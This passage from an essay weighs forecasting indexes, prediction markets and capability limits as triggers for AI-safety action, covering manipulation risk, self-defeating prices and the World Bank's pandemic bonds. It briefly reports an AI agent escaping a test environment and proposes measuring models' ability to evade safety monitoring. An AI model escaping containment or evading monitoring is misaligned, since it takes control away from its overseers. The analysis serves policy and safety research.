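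The superforecasters also did badly on the tournament's other AI questions, which were about three written tests for language models. Averaged over these and the olympiad, superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the progress that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. Well-calibrated forecasters would average about 50% on this measure, since results should beat their median half the time. If the four results were independent, calibrated forecasters would average as low as the superforecasters only about one time in a thousand, and as low as the experts about one time in 25. But the same kind of model improved on all four, so the results aren't independent and may reflect one large mistake rather than four.

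These forecasters were too optimistic about two other technologies, so they weren't simply skeptical of technology in general. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air by a factor of at least 30.

### The market before the result

Manifold's market on the bet ran for more than three years, so its price shows how an index might have moved. The table combines several copies of *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* with comments from the time.

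| When | Probability | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 58%, then 40% | One trader bet heavily against gold |
| Late July 2024 | 69% | DeepMind's AI reached silver level |
| About January 2025 | 81–85% | OpenAI had shown much stronger reasoning models |
| July 2025, before the result | 40–45% | – |
| 19 July 2025 | 93% | OpenAI announced gold |

An alarm with a 50% threshold would have been ringing by July 2024, a year before the event, but it would have stopped the following spring or summer, shortly before AI won. A 75% threshold would have given about six months' notice, but that alarm would also have stopped shortly before the win, falsely reassuring people.

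A second Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, had stricter rules and fell in the same way. Its price did not become more accurate as more people bet. It was 77% with 52 traders, 69% with 142, 51% with 206, 44% with 294 and 38% with 318, the last reading before the result.

Traders had reasons for their doubts. In spring 2025 researchers found that leading language models scored under 5% on the American olympiad, which helps select the US team, and one trader thought this should be big news to many AI enthusiasts on Manifold. DeepMind's silver-level system had taken up to three days on some problems. Other traders worried that the organisers would pick problems that are hard for machines, or that AI companies wouldn't bother to compete. Traders also argued at length about how the question should resolve, because the original exchange mentioned both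 "end of 2025" and AI "built before the IMO", and a model that takes the test in December could have seen the answers in its training data. Christiano eventually settled this in the comments.

The price of 40% may even have been reasonable. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. The medal therefore depended partly on an unusually easy set of problems. Christiano had given AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and it failed to do so. By his own rules, a gold without that problem should change his views less than one with it.

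However, that defence makes the market less useful as an alarm. If the price mostly reflected luck in July 2025, its fall from 85% was weak evidence about AI, and a committee watching it would have been wrong to become less concerned.

Traders also bet real money on the question. Struct's *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025* shows a contract with 929 traders and $1 million of trading. It depended on confirmation from either of two prize competitions, one of which had at first required the AI to be open source. Near the end of the contract, traders were buying Yes for a tenth of a cent. An index that included it would have shown a milestone as almost impossible after AI had reached it.

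### Eighteen months of forecasts

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who had written an influential case for AGI by 2030, checked his own forecasts and other people's. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and it would have been fairly accurate to assume that what they promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

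Todd joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and was more bullish than most of its members. He forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems whose answers a computer can check. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, close to the 97% he had expected in 2030. He also forecast a score of 23% on a test of competitive programming by the end of 2026, and AI had scored more than twice that by the end of 2025.

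He identified two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged what a rising score means. When AI improves steadily, going from 2% to 4% on a hard test may take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees the first change and expects another two points will guess far too low.

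Forecasts were furthest off in pure mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. OpenAI solved one in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

Todd's list doesn't prove that every forecast of AI underestimates progress. Many of its tests are in mathematics or programming, so one underestimate of the reasoning models could account for most of the misses. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also found that forecasters did well over a single year. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their largest error was 20 points, on a hacking test where the forecast was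 again too low.

Even a one-year forecast can look outdated within months. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra guessed that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours, a little above the long-run trend. The best model measured at that point could do this for tasks of about five hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that a model released soon afterwards reached about twelve hours, and by early March she considered her forecast much too conservative. But the measurement was very uncertain, and the model's true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

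Some forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, has AI going from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to 75%. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

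The sharpest disagreement is about whether test results reflect real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from software tests with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations imply that AI can handle tasks 33 times as long as those it handles inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Todd agrees that the economy has changed little so far, as most forecasters expected. So forecasts underestimated test scores but were about right on the effects on jobs and economic output. An index with milestones based on real work, such as running a company at a profit, might not lag in the same way.

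### AI as a forecaster

AI may now be able to make the index's forecasts. An AI forecaster is usually a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides it through a long research process. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander asked one for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States will halve by 2040. It gave 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster 5–10%.

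Forecasts are usually scored by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put the best language model at 0.101 and superforecasters at 0.081. The models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and at that rate they would catch up in about fifteen months.

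AI models seem to have caught up with superforecasters roughly on schedule. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in 2026 the accuracy of several AI entries was consistent with that of superforecasters, though not clearly better. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, and that adjusting for this becomes less reliable every month. The company has an obvious commercial interest, but the objection is fair. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, ranked AI above the public and close to the Metaculus community, but behind professional forecasters.

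Newer evidence is stronger. Alexander (2026) wrote in November, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions, including in a Metaculus competition. One company's founder told him that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. A gain of nearly 60,000-fold is hard to explain by luck alone, although people whose AI lost money are less likely to mention it.

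For an index, low cost may matter as much as accuracy. Asking about 40 milestones every day at $8 each would cost about $117,000 a year, far less than the $100 million that *Aggressively reorienting* proposed for subsidising markets. Nobody would have to lock up money for ten years or worry about what a dollar will buy after AGI. The index could also include questions about what governments will do if AGI arrives in 2030, with no bets to refund if it doesn't.

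But AI forecasters are least proven on these kinds of question. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions, about a year before Alexander's article, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander talked to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. Causal questions are even harder, because a forecast that incidents will be more common if governments restrict AI might only mean that incidents lead to restrictions. Nobody can replay history to find out, so the institute is testing AI on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position and change one thing.

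Long-range forecasts take years to check. Nobody will know the answer to the question about colds, for example, until 2040. Two AI forecasters and a human agreed closely, but they may have read the same articles and could all be wrong for the same reason.

AI forecasters seem to share human forecasters' weakness at predicting AI progress. In early summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI solved one within a few months. Alexander calls AI an anomaly among forecasting subjects because methods that work on other subjects seem to fail on it, although some experts he consulted doubt that forecasting AI is a special problem.

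### How late an index would have been

The clearest cases are forecasts that gave a date for a milestone AI has since reached. The survey of AI researchers in the first row comes from 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, and the other rows come from Todd.

| Milestone | Forecast | Reached | Early by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing simple Python code | About 2027 (AI researchers, 2022) | 2023 or 2024 | 3–4 years |
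| Software tasks of three hours, 80% success | End of 2026 (most of Todd's panel) | April 2026 | 8 months |
| $90 billion combined revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic | End of 2026 (superforecasters) | July 2026 or earlier | At least 5 months |
| About 95% on FrontierMath | 2030 (Todd, 2025) | September 2026 | Over 3 years |
| Solving a problem of the Millennium Prize class | About 2054 (AI researchers, 2024) | September 2026 | About 28 years |

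An alarm based on an index of these forecasts would mostly have gone off late. If someone had wanted two years' notice of AI that can write simple Python, the alarm would not have gone off in 2022, when researchers expected it in five years. It would have gone off in 2023, when they brought the date forward to 2025, but AI may already have been able to do it. For the Millennium Prize problems, forecasters put the probability at 5% a few months beforehand, so only an alarm with a very low threshold would have gone off.

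The choice of forecasters makes a large difference. In 2022, three years before the olympiad gold, an index of Manifold traders' forecasts would have given it a substantial probability, while an index of superforecasters' forecasts would have been near zero. Forecasts by company leaders would have triggered the alarm somewhat early, which is arguably better than triggering it late. But the public has good reason to distrust people who are using their predictions to raise money.

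A designer could not reliably correct for the lateness by lowering the threshold, because the errors in the table range from five months to 28 years and nobody knows how far to lower it. Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Todd says that his predictions improved after he corrected his two errors at the end of 2025, and the Metaculus users who had been too slow about the weaker system in early 2022 were too fast a year later. If the threshold were set to offset the old bias, the alarm would ring too early once forecasters had corrected that bias themselves.

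## What happens when action is tied to the index

An index that nobody has promised to act on is just more evidence. To make it an alarm, someone has to attach a trigger, a rule fixed in advance that ties an action to the index crossing a threshold. The rule must specify who acts, what they do, how long the index must stay above the threshold first, and when the action ends. Manifold's market on the mathematical olympiad stood above 50% for months but fell below it shortly before AI won gold, so a rule that lifted precautions at 49% would have lifted them just before they were needed.

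### Money that waits for a forecast

The spring 2026 essay *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* describes a trigger for funding. A funder could promise to release $100 million if an AI-enabled cyberattack ever causes more than $1 billion of damage. If the funder sees only a 1% chance of such an attack, the promise is cheap, with an expected cost of $1 million, and it protects against the funder being wrong about the threat. The funder could instead release the money once a trusted forecast of the attack reaches 5%, 50% or 75%, possibly long before the attack.

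Acting earlier costs more. An accurate forecast that starts at 1% has at most a 2% chance of ever reaching 50%, and at most a 20% chance of ever reaching 5%. The average cost of the promise is therefore at most $2 million with a trigger at 50%, and at most $20 million with a trigger at 5%.

The essay also asks decision-makers to announce beforehand which decisions will depend on which forecasts. Since the real threat may be one that nobody has listed, the essay recommends funding general emergency response as well as defences against specific dangers.

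Robin Hanson has long argued for a much more ambitious system called futarchy, in which voters choose what the government should aim for and markets determine which policies would achieve it. No country is governed this way. Most published proposals for AI triggers use tests of what models can do now rather than forecasts.

### How often the alarm would be wrong

If an accurate market price on the danger itself triggers the alarm, that price already gives the probability that the danger is real. But the level of an index of milestones isn't a probability of AGI, so a designer has to work out how strongly the alarm indicates AGI.

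In a hypothetical set of 1,000 occasions on which the alarm could ring, AGI is close on 50. If the alarm rings on 80% of those 50 occasions and on 10% of the other 950, it rings correctly 40 times and falsely 95 times. When it rings, the chance that AGI is close is 40 in 135, or about 30%. When it doesn't ring, the chance is 10 in 865, or about 1.2%.

At 30%, an action is worthwhile if it would prevent harm worth at least 3.4 times its cost when the danger is real. Many preparations easily meet this standard. Governments could rehearse an emergency, hire inspectors or secure important software for a few hundred million dollars, and most of this work would be useful even after a false alarm.

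A halt to AI development is harder to justify. Suppose it would cost $300 billion and would cut the risk of human extinction by five percentage points if AGI is close. Suppose also that someone values preventing extinction at $100 trillion, less than a year of the world's output. The halt is then worth about $1.5 trillion on average when the alarm rings and only $58 billion when it is silent, so the alarm changes the decision. But if other countries kept developing AI, the halt might cut the risk by only half a point. It would then be worth about $150 billion when the alarm rings, less than it would cost, so people who agree about the alarm can still disagree about the halt.

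A stricter alarm would be more convincing. If it rang in half the cases where AGI was close and in only 1% of the cases where it wasn't, a ringing alarm would mean a 72% chance that AGI is close. But it would miss the other half of the real cases. A sensible design might use a low threshold for preparation and a high one for a halt.

False alarms also reduce trust. With a 10% chance of one each year, there is a 65% chance of at least one in ten quiet years. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

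The damage could be worse when people need others to respond too. In the earlier game with ten researchers, each should ignore the alarm if they think any given colleague is less than about 64% likely to respond. A few false alarms could therefore end the response, even if most people still took the alarm fairly seriously. Telling the public from the start that about seven in ten alarms will be false would help. A false alarm rate that high is easier to accept if the usual response is a drill rather than a shutdown.

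It may also be impossible to tell which alarms were false. If governments halt development and AGI doesn't arrive, critics will call the alarm a mistake and supporters will say the halt worked.

### A price that prevents itself

The same ambiguity affects the price. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI reaches a dangerous milestone, which has an 80% chance of happening if governments do nothing and a 20% chance if they intervene. Governments have promised to intervene whenever the price is 50 cents or more. At those prices, traders expect an intervention, so the contract is worth only 20 cents and they sell. Below 50 cents, they expect no intervention, so it is worth 80 cents and they buy. The market therefore has no price that matches the chance of the milestone once traders account for how governments would respond to that price.

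In practice the contract would still trade at some price, because traders would doubt the promise. If they thought governments were equally likely to intervene or back down at 50 cents, the milestone would have a 50% chance and 50 cents would be the right price. But that price would make sense only because nobody could count on the response, and an alarm is supposed to let everyone count on it.

A response that scales with the price avoids the contradiction. Suppose governments respond at full strength if the price is $1, at half strength if it is 50 cents, and so on. At 50 cents, the response achieves half of the possible 60-point reduction and lowers the chance from 80% to 50%, which matches the price.

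However, the price now understates how dangerous inaction would be. The table is based on the assumption that a full response always cuts the chance of the milestone by three quarters.

| Chance if governments do nothing | Consistent price |
|---|---|
| 20% | 17¢ |
| 40% | 31¢ |
| 60% | 41¢ |
| 80% | 50¢ |
| 100% | 57¢ |

An alarm set at 60 cents would never go off, even if the milestone were certain to be reached without a response. Governments could use the table in reverse to work out the underlying danger, but only if they knew how effective their response would be.

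Economists have studied this problem in monetary policy. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, examined the idea of a central bank using private forecasts of inflation, including those implied by asset prices, to set policy. If the bank always brought forecasts back to its target, they would stay at the target and the bank couldn't tell from them which action was needed. They found that strict targeting of forecasts typically leaves no consistent set of expectations, while looser rules can allow several. They concluded that private forecasts may be useful, but a central bank ultimately needs its own explicit model of the economy.

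In *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2009), Bond, Goldstein and Prescott analysed the same difficulty for company boards and bank regulators. Suppose a company's shares are worth $60 if a bad chief executive stays and $80 if the board replaces that person. They are also worth $80 under a mediocre chief executive who isn't worth replacing. A price of $80 could mean that the chief executive is bad and traders expect a replacement, or that no replacement is needed. The board can't tell which, even though traders know.

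In their model, the outcome depends on how precise the board's own information is. If it is fairly precise, the board can interpret the price and act correctly. If it is moderately precise, the board may misread the market and intervene too much or too little. If it is poor, the board can't learn what it needs from the price. So an index can't replace government inspectors who understand AI, and it is most useful to a government that already has them.

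A trigger can also discourage the traders who know most. Bond and Goldstein (2009), in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, show that when a government acts on what it learns from a price, speculators may have less reason to trade on what they know. In the example above, someone who knows that the milestone is 80% likely without intervention would normally buy at 40 cents. But if those purchases push the price to 50 cents and trigger an intervention, the contract is worth only 20 cents, and the trader loses money despite having estimated the 80% correctly.

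### Ways to break the circle

One remedy is a contract in which the exchange cancels all bets and refunds everyone if governments intervene. The price can then stay at 80 cents while governments act on it, because it reflects what traders think would happen without intervention.

But if governments always intervene above 50 cents, the exchange will refund every bet made at those prices. Traders then have nothing to gain from getting the price right, and a price of 90 cents means little more than a price of 60. Not intervening in some randomly chosen cases would restore the incentive, but nobody would want to do that when the risk is a catastrophe.

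Conditional prices can also mislead because governments don't intervene at random. Suppose the chance of reaching the milestone without intervention is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, and officials have private information about which. They intervene in 80% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the safer ones. The cases without intervention are mostly the safer ones, so a contract conditional on no intervention costs about 25 cents. If officials never intervened, the chance would average 50%, so someone who took the price as the risk of doing nothing would underestimate that risk by half.

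Bond and colleagues suggest other remedies, including watching several securities at once, publishing what the decision-maker knows, and adding a prediction market on the intervention itself. If the milestone contract costs 50 cents and a contract on a halt costs 2 cents, traders mostly think the danger is moderate. If the halt contract also costs 50 cents, they probably think the danger would be much greater without a halt.

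The simplest remedy is to use the index for actions that don't affect the milestone. *Aggressively reorienting* compares AI forecasts to weather forecasts, which let people prepare for a flood before it arrives. Opening shelters doesn't stop the rain, so the forecast remains correct. Likewise, training emergency staff or securing hospital computers would reduce the harm from dangerous AI without changing when a company builds it. Prices are least reliable for triggering a halt, because a halt is meant to prevent the event that traders are predicting.

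### Traders who want to move the alarm

Once an index can halt a project, people will want to move the index for reasons other than trading profit. An AI company might try to push it down, and campaigners for a pause might try to push it up.

Manipulating a market usually costs money, because other traders can profit by trading against it. The economists Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied attempts to manipulate American election markets over more than a century, and made random trades of their own on a small market during the 2000 presidential election. In both cases prices moved at first but soon returned close to where they had been. In a laboratory experiment by Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter, traders with an incentive to distort the price didn't make it less accurate, because the other traders expected the manipulation and adjusted for it.

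The evidence from smaller markets is less comforting. In *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025), Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi deliberately shifted prices in 817 markets. The effects partly faded but were still visible 60 days later. Markets were harder to manipulate when they had more traders and more activity, or when people could check the price against another source. AI milestone markets have few traders and often no other source to check.

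Subsidies may not be enough to protect the markets from manipulation. Suppose a market uses Hanson's automated trader with a loss limit of $1 million, the correct price is 60 cents, and the alarm rings at 50 or above. Pushing the price just below 50 takes about $263,000, but the manipulator recovers most of that on average, for an expected loss of only $29,000. If other traders corrected the price every day for a month and the manipulator pushed it down again each time, the expected loss would be about $870,000. Anthropic's revenue is around $65 billion a year, or roughly $180 million a day, so even a short delay to a halt could be worth far more than the manipulation would cost.

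Moving an index of 40 such markets by the same amount would cost 40 times as much, which a large AI company could still afford. Informed traders would earn what the manipulator lost, which should attract more informed traders. Averaging prices over several weeks would defeat brief attacks but also delay a real alarm. Regulators can also punish manipulation, but it can be hard to distinguish from an honest bet. For example, a company may be selling contracts on a milestone because it knows that its latest experiment failed.

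### Forecasts that change beliefs

A forecast can also make the event it predicts more likely. Suppose a research method would have a 50% chance of success without extra funding, and each percentage point in the published forecast attracts enough funding to raise that chance by a third of a point. The only accurate forecast is then 75%, because 50 + 75/3 = 75. Similarly, a high forecast for AGI might persuade investors that it is close, and their money could make it arrive sooner. An alarm intended to slow development would then speed it up unless people responded to the alarm quickly.

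A forecast that people act on can be correct at two different values. If investors don't fund AI when the price is below 50 cents, and AI then has a 30% chance of reaching the milestone, 30 cents is a correct price. If a price above 50 cents attracts enough money to raise the chance to 70%, then 70 cents is also correct. The price could jump from one to the other without any news about the technology.

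Forecasters also read one another's forecasts. If newspapers report the index, forecasters who treat the articles as new evidence count the same evidence twice. Traders on an exchange can profit by correcting the resulting error, but Metaculus users can't.

*Aggressively reorienting* acknowledges that forecasts can become propaganda. An organiser can write leading questions, recruit forecasters who already agree, and ask for probabilities without requiring anyone to risk money. The result looks like a neutral measurement, and because it spreads common knowledge, it could make a slanted view seem widely accepted. Requiring forecasters to bet real money discourages false answers, but the questions can still be slanted. Sceptics would have good reason to distrust an alarm if people who had wanted a pause for years chose all of its questions, weights and threshold. Having opponents of a pause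 write half of the questions would probably make the alarm more credible than a larger subsidy would.

### A trigger that paid late

The World Bank has put a trigger for catastrophe funding into practice. Its president, Jim Yong Kim, introduced the idea of pandemic bonds at Georgetown University in January 2015, after the Ebola outbreak in West Africa (Alloway 2020, *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped*). Investors would receive interest, but if a serious outbreak met conditions written in advance, they would lose some of their money, which would go to the world's poorest countries. The bonds were meant to avoid the slow fundraising that had delayed the response to Ebola.

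In July 2017 the World Bank arranged up to $425 million of cover through bonds and similar contracts with insurers. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus:

- At least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries eligible for World Bank loans or grants.
- More than one country with at least 20 deaths.
- Laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of cases.
- Exponential growth in the number of cases in those eligible countries.
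- At least 12 weeks since the start of the outbreak.

Because the outbreak was dated to the end of December 2019, the last condition alone ruled out a payment before late March, no matter how many people died.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 January | The World Health Organization declares an international emergency |
| 31 March | Case numbers first satisfy the growth condition |
| 16 April | An independent company confirms that all the conditions hold |
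| 24 April | The first $63 million arrives in the fund |
| 27 April | The fund's steering body divides $195.84 million among 64 countries |
| 30 September | All of the money has reached its recipients |

The trigger was met eleven weeks after the international declaration of an emergency that the whole world already knew about. The World Bank's *Financial Intermediary Funds (FIFs)* describes the scheme as helping to stop outbreaks from becoming pandemics, but the rules did not allow countries to spend the money on preparedness. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in Covid 19 response* (2020), Bodo Ellmers of the Global Policy Forum called this the scheme's fundamental flaw, since it would pay only once a pandemic was under way.

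The World Bank said in its defence that its poorest members had only 0.62% of reported cases when the conditions were met, but countries with few tests would report few cases. Donors got back more money than the $107.2 million they had paid in premiums.

The trigger had already failed to pay for Ebola. An outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo that began in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but it never caused the 20 deaths in a second country that the trigger required. The automatic rule was supposed to avoid slow political decisions, but help came faster from a separate cash fund that a committee could release at its discretion. That fund provided $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in the country, and payments went out within days of approval.

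The Center for Global Development's *A Good Idea Executed Badly* argued against renewing the insurance, and the World Bank let it lapse in July 2020. GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* blamed the complicated conditions but defended the general idea, citing successful earthquake bonds in Mexico and Peru. Earthquakes are an easier case because instruments record their strength within minutes and nobody has to decide whether they are still growing.

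Investors wanted conditions that nobody could dispute, which meant counting deaths that had already happened. A trigger based on forecasts could have released money in January or February, but it would sometimes have paid out for outbreaks that stayed small, and investors would have charged more. Anyone who designs an AI trigger faces the same tradeoff, because the evidence that is easiest to verify, such as damage from a cyberattack, tends to arrive last.

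### Measuring models instead

AI companies already have triggers that don't depend on forecasts. Their safety frameworks specify in advance which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. One example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is the ability to help people with basic technical training build and use biological or chemical weapons. If a company's tests show that a model has the capability, the company must add protections before it continues. Sixteen AI companies signed commitments of this kind at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

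People can support a rule triggered by tests of an AI model's capabilities without agreeing on when AGI will arrive, as the funder Open Philanthropy points out. Adding safeguards also doesn't change what the test found, whereas a prediction market's price can shift because traders expect the action it would trigger. However, unless the company sets the threshold well below the dangerous level, the rule takes effect only once a dangerous model exists, which leaves no lead time. The company that would have to stop also usually runs the tests, and Open Philanthropy warned that they were not on track to be accurate enough for this role.

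In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed limits for the whole industry. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Jakub Pachocki wanted companies to use perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of eight is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely next words. Companies measure perplexity, or an equivalent number called the loss, after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Under Pachocki's plan, they would not go below an agreed level until they could better understand and monitor their models.

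A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman turned this into two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Limits on how far AI may surpass people should change over time, and a company should pass each one only after showing that its safeguards are sufficient. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman didn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also called *People must remain in control of the future*, saw the proposal as a fancy way of having no limits. But OpenAI had made some real sacrifices. Constantin reports that the company suspended work on its strongest models in September because an AI agent had escaped from a test environment, and that it has since published perplexity scores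 that are useful to competitors.

OpenAI's models barely improved at predicting text between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, as Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, although they became far more capable. The gains in capability came from later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Yudkowsky commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. If so, nobody can choose a perplexity limit that models will reliably reach before a particular danger appears.

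Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but argued that the loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He compared it with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

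| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also thought that companies could make the loss look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. A limit might also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

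A limit on perplexity could still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. Among those with equal perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as the scores of the best downloadable models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If this also holds for the leading companies' models, a limit would at most halve the pace. Ivanov was unsure that it would hold for them, particularly if a limit forced companies to put all their effort into other methods.

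Legal thresholds based on computing power have a similar problem. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws based on the scale of pretraining would become less effective as companies turned to other ways of improving models. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. California's law on frontier AI applies only to models trained with more than that.

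Kaplan proposed tracking three things alongside the loss: a model's capabilities after all its training, its ability to evade safety monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. These measures relate more directly to the danger than perplexity does, and the third could provide some warning before AGI arrives. But they are harder to define, and a company's judgement of how much AI speeds up its own research is easy to dispute.

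Measured limits give no advance warning, but forecasts could provide it. For example, an exchange could offer contracts on when auditors will first find a model that evades monitoring. A price of 30 cents on the contract for the coming year could trigger preparations, while only the auditors' finding could trigger a halt. A company would then gain little by manipulating the market, and a false alarm would lead only to a few unnecessary drills. But traders need a precise limit to bet on, and OpenAI has not yet proposed a figure for the first limit.
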